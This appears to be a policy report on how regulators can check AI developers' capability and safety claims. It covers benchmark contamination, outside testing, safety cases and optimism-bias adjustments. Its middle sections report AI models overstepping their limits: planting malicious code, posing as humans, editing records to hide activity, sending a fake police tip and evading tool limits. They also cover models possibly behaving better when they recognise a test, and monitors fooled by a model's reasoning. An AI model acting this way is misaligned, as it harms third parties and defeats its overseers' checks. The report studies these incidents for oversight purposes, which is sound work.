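A general impression of an AI model can mislead about a particular skill. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it might rival the best American systems. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI then tested its hacking ability, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent leading models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

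However, Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. A buyer who needs reliable software would care about the average, but a regulator should pay more attention to the single success, because an attacker can keep trying.

All three models came from Chinese developers. The comparisons don't show whether American companies choose their benchmarks more fairly.

### Leaked questions

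A model can score well because its training data contained the test. This can happen by accident, since developers train on huge amounts of internet text and people post benchmark questions online. In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had published in 2024, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the old test "increasingly contaminated", a warning that reduced the value of everyone's past scores, including OpenAI's own.

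OpenAI's announcement that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath raised suspicion because the company had commissioned and paid for the benchmark and already had many of the problems and solutions. Epoch admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not made its relationship with OpenAI clear enough. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems and solutions was verbal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

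Epoch AI can test for cheating on FrontierMath because it withheld some of the problems from OpenAI. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it held, its models should do better on those than on the rest. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, among the 48 hardest problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that it did not. GPT-5.4 Pro also did worse on the hardest problems that OpenAI had, solving 25% of them and 55% of the others. On the easier problems, it solved 52% of those for which OpenAI had the solutions and 42% of the rest, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant.

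The problems Epoch withheld may happen to be easier than the rest, which would hide some cheating. Epoch also did not run this check on the version of o3 that scored 25%. Still, the later results give no sign that OpenAI trained on the answers.

The benchmark itself had many faults. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, according to a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru. Outside testers' work needs checking too, and Epoch deserves some credit for publishing its corrections.

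### Proofs that anyone can check

Some developers' claims come with evidence that outsiders can check. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed. OpenAI also provided a version for which a checking program confirms that every step follows from the ones before it, so mathematicians don't have to trust the company.

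A reader still has to check that the theorem is the one the developer advertised. For example, OpenAI's result allows for an outside force. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that doesn't use one. A headline such as "AI solves Navier–Stokes" could describe either result.

Despite the usual objection to multiple attempts, it is fair to give a model several tries at a proof when a checking program can identify the one that worked. DeepSeek, for example, reported results on university-level competition problems in which a model got eight tries at each proof.

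Outsiders cannot confirm OpenAI's account of how it found the proof from the proof itself. The company said that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reported that Buckmaster believed OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denied having seen that work and said that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Only OpenAI's internal records could settle the matter, and outsiders do not have them.

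Anthropic faced a similar dispute that autumn. It said that about 950 copies of its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Biologists can examine the DNA sequences, but in early October nobody knew what the enzymes do. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them.

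These arguments are about how much the AI did without human help, which matters to a regulator even if it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to use the theorem or the enzyme. If 950 agents can make a discovery in a day unaided, other people could use them to make dangerous discoveries just as fast. The danger is smaller if experts chose where to look.

### Forecasts

Companies' forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in April 2019 that the company would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small paid service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. This error is larger than most delays in weapons programs.

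In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was already true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, but it was not true of the software industry as a whole. Because Amodei had not specified whose code he meant, both he and his critics could claim the facts supported them.

OpenAI's Sam Altman was, if anything, too cautious. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". A modest new result would have made that true, but OpenAI's models solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

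OpenAI also set itself the target of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that it had succeeded. In November it estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is rapid progress, but OpenAI both set the target and decided that it had met it, and there is no standard for how much a research intern must be able to do.

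Four forecasts by prominent people are far too few to give an average error. People also remember predictions because they were bold or turned out spectacularly right or wrong. A fair test would need every dated forecast a company made over several years, including the dull ones.

### AI-enabled weapons

Hardly any figures pair developers' claims about military AI with outside test results, although the Pentagon's decades of experience testing weapons should make this the best area for comparing the two. Toh and Ayoub (2026) conclude in *The Business of Military AI* that many claims about the technology's effectiveness remain untested.

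The evidence Toh and Ayoub do offer is discouraging. American start-ups sent self-flying drones to Ukraine that made frequent errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming. As in the Gulf War, combat exposed faults that buyers could have looked for in a realistic test. They also cite the Army's troubled augmented-reality headset, whose latest prototypes use AI to interpret what a soldier sees. Microsoft won a contract worth up to $22 billion for it in 2018 and later lost the work to Anduril.

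Toh and Ayoub work for the Brennan Center, which campaigns for stricter oversight of military AI, and they give no failure rates. They also report that military leaders credit Project Maven, which uses AI to search drone and satellite images, with greatly reducing the time needed to find and strike targets. Commanders can easily measure that time, but it is harder to measure whether the system picks the right targets. Accuracy matters more than speed, because if the system misidentifies people, faster strikes will kill civilians sooner.

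Government buyers are poorly placed to check developers' claims themselves. All five agencies in GAO's review of federal AI purchases told it they lacked enough technical experts. Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs had struggled to decide how to judge competing bids. White House guidance encourages agencies to test an AI product before signing a contract but does not require it. The disaster agency FEMA bought one system through an existing contract to save time, and then could not make the vendor test it.

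In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. It used a type of agreement that is exempt from most federal purchasing rules, which suits fast-moving companies. The Government Accountability Office has warned that such agreements can reduce accountability and transparency.

### Direction and size of the gap

In 13 of the cases above, both a developer's figure and an outside one are available. The developer's was more favorable in 11. The gap depended heavily on the type of test, and was under three points in all eight GPQA comparisons and seven or eight points in the two on fixing software. The large gaps, for o3, Llama 4 and Workado's detector, arose when outsiders tested a different version of the product or used it for a different purpose.

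Benchmark scores therefore resemble the F-117's hit rate more than a weapon's cost estimate. The developer has usually measured something real, and the main question is whether that measurement tells the official what they need to know. Discounting every score equally would be too harsh on GPQA results and far too lenient on claims like Workado's.

Thirteen pairs are a tiny share of the thousands of scores developers have published, and eight of the pairs come from a single benchmark. Testers choose prominent models, and reporters write about large discrepancies. The set also contains little about the newest systems. Morph noted that, as of late October, neither standard leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro had a score for Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

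Regulators should worry most about developers understating what a model can do, and none of these checks found a large understatement. This is weak reassurance, because outside testers tend to get less out of a model than its developer does, so they would often miss an ability that the developer had missed or chosen not to mention.

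## What outside checks have found about AI safety claims

Outsiders can rerun most benchmarks, but they learn whether a model behaves safely only when it has a chance to do harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, unintentionally gave several models that chance.

### The July 2026 test

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes a comparison of two simulated computer networks that AISI uses to measure hacking ability. Its staff tested seven models on the networks, with 122 runs in total. In each run, the model had to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

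In 10 of the 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organizations unconnected to the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about a fifth.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It expected a machine in the exercise to download the code. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's account. The task instructions had mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, and the model first tried methods the rules allowed. When those failed, it opened a GitHub account through the anonymity network Tor, submitted the code and emailed the project's maintainers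 while posing as a human. An outside programmer warned the maintainers that the code was malicious, so the model created another false identity to vouch for it.

AISI adds that after someone publicly challenged the model, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI ran the test badly in some ways. The behavior began on July 25, but AISI noticed it only on July 28, when the Tor traffic set off a general security alert. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behavior. But the faulty instructions do not fully explain it, because in some runs a model acted this way even when it had what it needed to solve the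 task as intended.

Anthropic took a harsher view of the incident over time. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" such systems. By October, after its own investigation, it described the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

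### Replaying the attack

During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was deceiving as simulated "personas". If it had simply been mistaken about that, telling it the truth should have stopped the deception. AISI and Anthropic each tested this by restarting the model partway through the run, with simulated websites in place of real ones, and editing the information it had. The table combines Anthropic's results, as Bot Mutiny reports them, with those from AISI's full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

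| Who | Restarted from | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Added a note to the model's reasoning that real people might be harmed | Began the attack in 13% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | Stopped in 2% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Showed that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
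| AISI | Just before submitting the code | Added 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was real | Continued in all 25 replays |
| AISI | Just before submitting the code | Also added an instruction not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |

Timing probably explains much of why a warning worked well for Anthropic while the clarifications had no effect for AISI. Anthropic's warning worked before the attack had begun, but hardly anything worked once it was under way, which Anthropic attributes to "momentum". AISI restarted the model from a point where the model had already prepared the code. The edits also differed, since Anthropic rewrote the model's own reasoning while AISI rewrote a summary of the model's work so far.

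AISI also asked Mythos 5 about the attack directly. Given enough clarifications, the model usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When it resumed the task with the same information, it still attacked. Five of the six other models in this comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, although for some of them the gap nearly disappeared when AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real. A regulator who asks a model whether an action would be wrong therefore learns little about whether the model will take it.

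Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a trap, though many programmers use them. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" but say they would need details of the model's training to confirm the cause.

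The two investigations were not fully independent, because AISI and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings. AISI also used an Anthropic model, Opus 5, to simulate the websites and to classify what the other models did. If Opus 5 tends to misjudge some kinds of behavior, AISI's figures include those misjudgments.

### What Anthropic had said before

Mythos 5 attacked real targets in Anthropic's own hacking evaluations as well as in AISI's test. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which an outside partner's faulty setup had connected models to the internet during these evaluations. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database.

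Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, saying the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about its model's beliefs based on what the model said.

Earlier system cards had described milder versions of the same faults. Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had searched a computer for users' login details. A careful reader could have learned from them that these models sometimes reasoned their way around a rule, but not that one would deceive strangers for days. Anthropic also didn't foresee this. It wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment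 of this severity was present" (misalignment means a model acting against its developer's intentions). It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real.

None of this refutes Anthropic's claims about the products it sells, because those products include filters that the testers had switched off. Anthropic ran its safeguards on the records of the three July incidents and found that Fable 5's hacking filters would have blocked all three. However, monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A safeguard that relies on the model's account of its actions can fail at the same time as the model. These results also come from Anthropic. In September, it signed an agreement for METR to investigate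 with access to its staff and transcripts.

### Reporting on oneself

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) disclosed less serious behavior on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified them and briefed the White House.

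Claude used one of the forms, which belonged to the Philadelphia police, to send an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing embarrassing cases that outsiders would have struggled to find. But it can disclose only what it notices, and the police waited two months because Anthropic had not noticed sooner. Anthropic also judged for itself that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request, so readers could not easily check that judgment.

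Anthropic's searches for past incidents have also missed some. The July disclosure followed a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a set that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

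Officials who compare developers by the number of incidents they report also need to know how extensively each one searched. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts can report more incidents than one that searches a few thousand, even if its models behave better.

Outside reviewers can also find problems in that search. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents, and OpenAI then widened the monitoring.

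### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on the information they disclose about their models. The average was 40 in the 2025 edition, according to Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on basic information about the model itself. No major developer adequately reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data.

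Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that developers publish the least evidence for the claims that matter most. For example, when a company reports that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons above some threshold, it almost never publishes the test procedure or the reason for the threshold. This is their reading of current practice, not a count of system cards, but it matches the gaps in Anthropic's claim about blocking the Amazon technique.

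Vishwarupe and colleagues describe Anthropic as unusually open about Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. The company published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organizations published evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the main safety results, because key sections were redacted and many of the tests were internal.

A transparency score measures how much a company publishes, so a company can score well and still be wrong about its model or break its promises. Companies revise their safety frameworks, so checking a promise requires its exact original wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several changes to the company's safety framework since the previous report, including new thresholds for AI that automates research and for help with biological and chemical weapons. A company that changes a threshold before reaching it has not broken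 a promise, but a researcher who scored the company only against the newest version would miss the change.

### Why a passed test proves less than it does for a weapon

People who test an AI model have to consider that it may recognize the test and behave better, or worse, than it would in real use. Weapons testers didn't have this problem, since a missile cannot distinguish a practice target from an enemy. They mainly had to worry about officials who chose easy test conditions, as the Army did for the Sergeant York gun.

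AISI ran into this when it tried to measure how common the July behavior was. It wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, told each model which target was in scope, and recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else.

| Model | Developer | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
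| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags as its predecessor. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model misbehaved more often than earlier OpenAI models in a hacking challenge where every permitted method had failed. These findings can both be true, because such a challenge is very different from writing code for colleagues. An official who had read only OpenAI's figure would have expected the model to behave better in both settings.

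Astra's 32% is hard to interpret, however, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. AISI replies that the attacks were outside the task's limits even in a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated, so a model's statement that its target is fake is not a good excuse.

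The newer Anthropic models may have looked safer than they are because they recognized that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Its successors attacked far less but raised that possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall in attacks, from 60% to nearly zero, came from better behavior and how much came from the models getting better at guessing that they were in a test.

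Tests can also miss rare behavior. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. The uncertainty is larger still because AISI ran the same 100 scenarios three times. If the model misbehaved in one of every 10,000 tasks, a test of 300 runs would probably miss the problem, but if customers gave it a million long tasks a day, there would be 100 incidents daily.

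Anthropic's first scan found six runs with attacks on real systems among about 141,000 transcripts. But when Anthropic built a test that imitated the incident with the malicious package, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Testers had missed the problem because they had not thought of this situation, so more runs of the old tests would not have helped. Short tests could have missed the attacks too, because they came late in long tasks. Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

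Small changes in the scenario can also produce very different figures for the same model. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of AISI's simulations, but it took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's imitation of the package incident. Here the developer's own test was much harsher. A model has no single "true" rate of misbehavior, because the rate depends on the tasks people give it. Officials also cannot infer the rate from how capable a model is. In a separate analysis of hacking tests, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as capability rose.

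A passed test also applies only to the version tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no instances. One of the four was a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, so the result is weaker evidence about the released model. Changes after release can also make a result out of date. In addition, two of the models frequently refused to do some of the work, so they had no opportunity to sabotage it.

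### Can behavioral tests support the claims at all?

Laws and voluntary rules increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that test results cannot verify the absence of a hidden objective, no matter how many tests a model passes or how well the scenarios are chosen. Testers mostly see what a model writes and does, and a model that conceals an objective throughout the tests would leave the same record as a model without one.

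One analysis of AI laws and policy documents calls a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders cannot reproduce the evidence under similar conditions, or if that kind of evidence could not support the conclusion even when accurate. A fragile claim may still be true. The analysis argues that behavioral tests work well for showing that a model has a capability, or for measuring bias and robustness within stated limits, but fall short for showing that something harmful is absent. It found that none of the seven laws and policy documents it examined closely gave outside testers enough access to check every kind of claim the document covered.

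The argument is sound if the official needs proof, but officials usually have to act on probabilities. An official might think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If testing would expose such an objective 60% of the time, and a model without one always passes, a pass lowers the chance to about 4%, which is useful. If testing would never expose it, a pass leaves the chance at 10%, so the test is worthless for this purpose.

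Seth and Sankarapu describe the worthless case, and nobody knows how close current models are to it. Researchers can get some idea by training a model to have a secret objective and seeing whether other teams find it. In one such exercise that Seth and Sankarapu mention, teams with tools for examining the model's insides did much better than a team without access to its data. The detection rate for planted objectives may overstate how often teams would find objectives that arise naturally, but it is a better estimate than a guess.

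Seth and Sankarapu want outside testers to examine models' internal activity as well as their behavior. They cite a study in which simple statistical detectors caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Such detectors would be less useful where deception is rare. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, they would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity after the package incident and found only weak signs that this activity differed from what the model had said. Seth and Sankarapu accept that internal examination cannot yet replace behavioral tests, and propose adding it to the voluntary access that some testers already have.

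A developer can also use safeguards that don't depend on the model's intentions. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet, as its staff had intended. An inspector can check a network connection without knowing whether the model has a hidden objective.

### Safety cases

A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence, using some arguments about how the model behaves and others about what would contain it if it misbehaved. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration in September 2026. That November, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced them, along with a required review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

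OpenAI made its change after a containment failure in which a research model gained limited internet access. The company then paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI now says it trains frontier models without live internet access, continually tests the containment with its strongest models, and can use a central system to stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

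Anthropic's August risk report is an example of a full argument, with eight main claims. These include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about, and that safeguards would probably prevent several other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes.

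An outsider would first need to know which version of the model the case covers, which safeguards are on, and what people will use the model for. A case for Mythos 5 without filters in a hacking exercise needs different arguments from a case for Fable 5 with filters in an office.

The reviewer would then have to look for dangers that the case leaves out. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case missed serious fire risks because they assumed the aircraft was safe, and Anthropic's testers had not imagined an exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic claims in its report that its list of threats is sufficient. A reviewer can test that claim better by drawing up a separate list before reading the company's.

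Several arguments also count for less if they all depend on the same evidence. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that unknown, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and rates each as showing only that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If each reason halved the odds by itself, four independent reasons would cut them to a sixteenth of their starting value, but four that relied on the same flawed test might only halve them. A reviewer would have to trace each reason back to its data to find out whether they are independent.

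Someone checking a safety case would need more than summaries. AISI could replay the July attack because it had the full transcript, the model's unedited reasoning, and a copy of the model with its filters off. It still could not explain why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did, because it lacked information about the training. A checker would need all of this, including the training information, as well as the tests that went badly and any objections from the company's own staff.

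Some parts would be much easier to check than others. An inspector could test OpenAI's 35-second limit by ordering an unannounced halt, timing it, and repeating the test after the system changes. No similar trial could confirm that unknown misalignment is very unlikely. For claims like that, the company should state in advance which findings would make it withdraw the case, so that after a new incident it reviews the case again instead of only offering a new explanation.

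## How to turn a claim into a figure a regulator can use

An official who knows that similar claims have usually been too favorable still has to decide how far to adjust the next one, and two equally skeptical officials can choose very different numbers. An AI regulator could base its method on the UK Treasury's rules for project estimates, though it would have much less evidence to work with.

### Reference-class forecasting

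Flyvbjerg's method has four steps. The forecaster:

1. chooses a set of finished projects that resemble the new one
2. calculates how far each project missed its estimate and plots the errors from smallest to largest
3. decides how much risk of exceeding the adjusted figure is acceptable
4. reads off the error at that point and adds it to the new estimate

A government can use past overruns to adjust a cost estimate without predicting what will go wrong. In UK government data on 355 rail projects, half of the projects overran by no more than 19%, and 80% overran by no more than 60%. Suppose planners estimate that a new railway will cost £100 million. If the government accepts a 50% risk of exceeding its budget, it should budget £119 million. If it accepts only a 20% risk, it should budget £160 million.

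Choosing the projects is the hardest step. Cantarelli and colleagues note that a broad class such as "roads" contains many projects that differ a lot from one another, while a narrow class may contain too few to be reliable. The UK government considers fewer than 20 too few. It had only 18 British rail projects, so it recommends using the international set.

The rail data also show that large overruns became less likely as planning advanced. The 80th-percentile overrun was 121% at the earliest of three stages, 77% at the next and 60% at the last. The median was 19% at all three, so planning had ruled out many of the worst outcomes but did not improve the typical estimate.

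Planners used the method for a tram line in Edinburgh. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), their first estimate of £320 million rose to £357 million if they accepted a 50% risk of overrun, and to £400 million if they accepted a 20% risk. The line opened in 2014, shorter than planned, and cost about £776 million. A budget set at the 80th percentile does not cover the worst fifth of outcomes.

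People who run a project often argue that it is safer than others in its class. They may be right, but *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjusting a forecast on these grounds can bring back the bias the method was meant to remove. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) likewise recommends that downward adjustments pass "a critical test of objectivity".

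### The UK Treasury's percentages

Departments that lack their own data can use standard adjustments for optimism. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* lists these percentages for construction and equipment costs:

| Type of project | Starting adjustment | Target by the time of contract |
|---|---|---|
| Standard building | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard building | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% |
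| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment, software and leading-edge development | 200% | 10% |

The starting figure is the average past overrun at the outline stage of planning. The Treasury calls it an "upper bound", but many projects overran by more. Officials lower the figure as the project team deals with the usual causes of overruns. They need "clear and tangible evidence" of each improvement, and somebody independent should verify it.

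HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an unusual engineering project estimated to cost £100 million. Officials add 66%, which brings the total to £166 million. The team then finds a risk that would add £30 million and spends £10 million to prevent it. The estimate rises to £110 million, the adjustment falls from £66 million to £36 million, and the total falls to £146 million.

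That example is generous to the project because it removes the full £30 million regardless of how likely the risk was. If the problem had only a 50% chance of occurring, preventing it saved £15 million on average. Still, the rule gives the project team a reason to produce evidence, since each verified improvement lowers the figure officials apply to the project.

### Whether the adjustments improved forecasts

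The best evidence is *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021), which compares British projects before and after the government required the method. An earlier Treasury study had found an average overrun of 38% in 50 large public projects. Among 39 large transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019, the average was 5%.

Park also looked at 68 American transport projects whose planners had not used the method. British officials aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of their projects did. American officials aimed for a 70% chance, and 53% of theirs did. The comparison makes it less likely that better construction techniques alone explain the British improvement.

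The size of the effect is uncertain, because the earlier British study covered a wider mix of projects and Park's data leave out canceled ones. A larger budget is also easier to stay within, so the fall in overruns doesn't show that projects became cheaper. Individual forecasts remained poor, with the British results ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over. The adjustments seem to have corrected the average error without making it much easier to tell which projects would overrun.

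Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that British rail estimates rose by only 7% on average between planning stages once they included the adjustments and other allowances. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers and found generally favorable but mixed results. In Iceland, for example, a researcher saw no clear reason to adopt the method because road forecasts were already fairly accurate.

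### Adjusting a $10 billion weapons estimate

Suppose a US military service says a new weapon will cost $10 billion, at a time when budgets are tight. The 45 programs McNicol studied from the years of tight budgets after 1986 are a reasonable reference class. Their costs grew by 37% on average, and 12 of them overran by more than half. How much an official should adjust the $10 billion estimate depends on what they want to know.

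| Question | Adjustment | Adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|
| What will the weapon cost on average if nobody adds to it? | about 25% | $12.5 billion |
| What will it cost on average, including later upgrades? | 37% | $13.7 billion |
| What budget has only a 20% risk of being too small? | more than 50% | more than $15 billion |

The first row leaves out the roughly 12 percentage points that McNicol attributed to decisions to buy more capability. The last row follows from the count of large overruns, which was 12 of 45 programs, or 27%. A budget of $15 billion would have been too small more than a quarter of the time, so the 80th percentile must be higher. Finding it exactly would require the figure for each program.

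The mean is the right figure for a buyer of many weapons, because the cheap ones offset the expensive ones. If the Pentagon bought 45 such weapons and reserved $15 billion for each, it would set aside about $58 billion more than it needed. An official responsible for one program has no such offset and may prefer the higher figure.

The choice of class matters about as much as the choice of percentile. McNicol's averages for 1965 to 2009 were 42% for programs approved when money was tight, which would give $14.2 billion, and 15% for those approved when it was plentiful, which would give $11.5 billion. RAND's average of 46%, as DefenceTalk reports it, would give $14.6 billion. Officials should therefore record which class they used and show the figure that a plausible alternative would have given.

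### How far a favorable report should move a regulator

A reference class shows how often similar claims have held up. The regulator then receives evidence about the particular claim, usually a favorable test report from the developer. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the size of the change:

*odds after the report = odds before × (chance of this report if the claim is true ÷ chance of this report if the claim is false)*

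Suppose half of similar claims have turned out to be true, so the odds start at 1 to 1. A good test would pass a safe system 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the developer's way of reporting matters.

| What the developer does | Chance of a favorable report if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Regulator's belief after a favorable report |
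|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one test and publishes the result either way | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Runs five independent tests and publishes only the best | almost 100% | 41% | 71% |
| Reports success whatever happens | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the top row, 90% divided by 10% is 9, so the odds become 9 to 1. In the bottom row, the division gives 1, so the odds don't change and the regulator learns nothing from the report, even if it is accurate. The engineer's report on the Patriot missile was close to this second case, because it counted a success wherever nobody had found damage.

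Regulators can easily count the same evidence twice. If every past claim in the reference class came with a favorable report, and half of those claims were still false, the 50% starting figure already accounts for such reports, so another one should barely change it. Only evidence that the past claims usually lacked, such as a test by an outsider, should change the figure much.

Cantarelli and colleagues describe a project forecasting study by Robert Bordley in which a forecast that combined a reference class with a model of the specific project had smaller errors than a forecast based on either alone. Bordley tested this on simulated decisions, so it is less certain how much it would help a working regulator.

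### A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguard blocks 99% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking. The numbers in this example are invented. The developer made 10,000 attempts, and 100 got through.

The regulator first checks what the developer counted. Half of the attempts were crude requests that the model refuses even with the safeguard switched off, so they didn't test the safeguard. Among the other 5,000 attempts, 100 succeeded, a safeguard failure rate of 2%. The developer had also counted 50 partial answers as blocked, although they would have helped an attacker, and including them raises the rate to 3%. As with the F-117's hit rate, the result depends heavily on the denominator and the definition of success.

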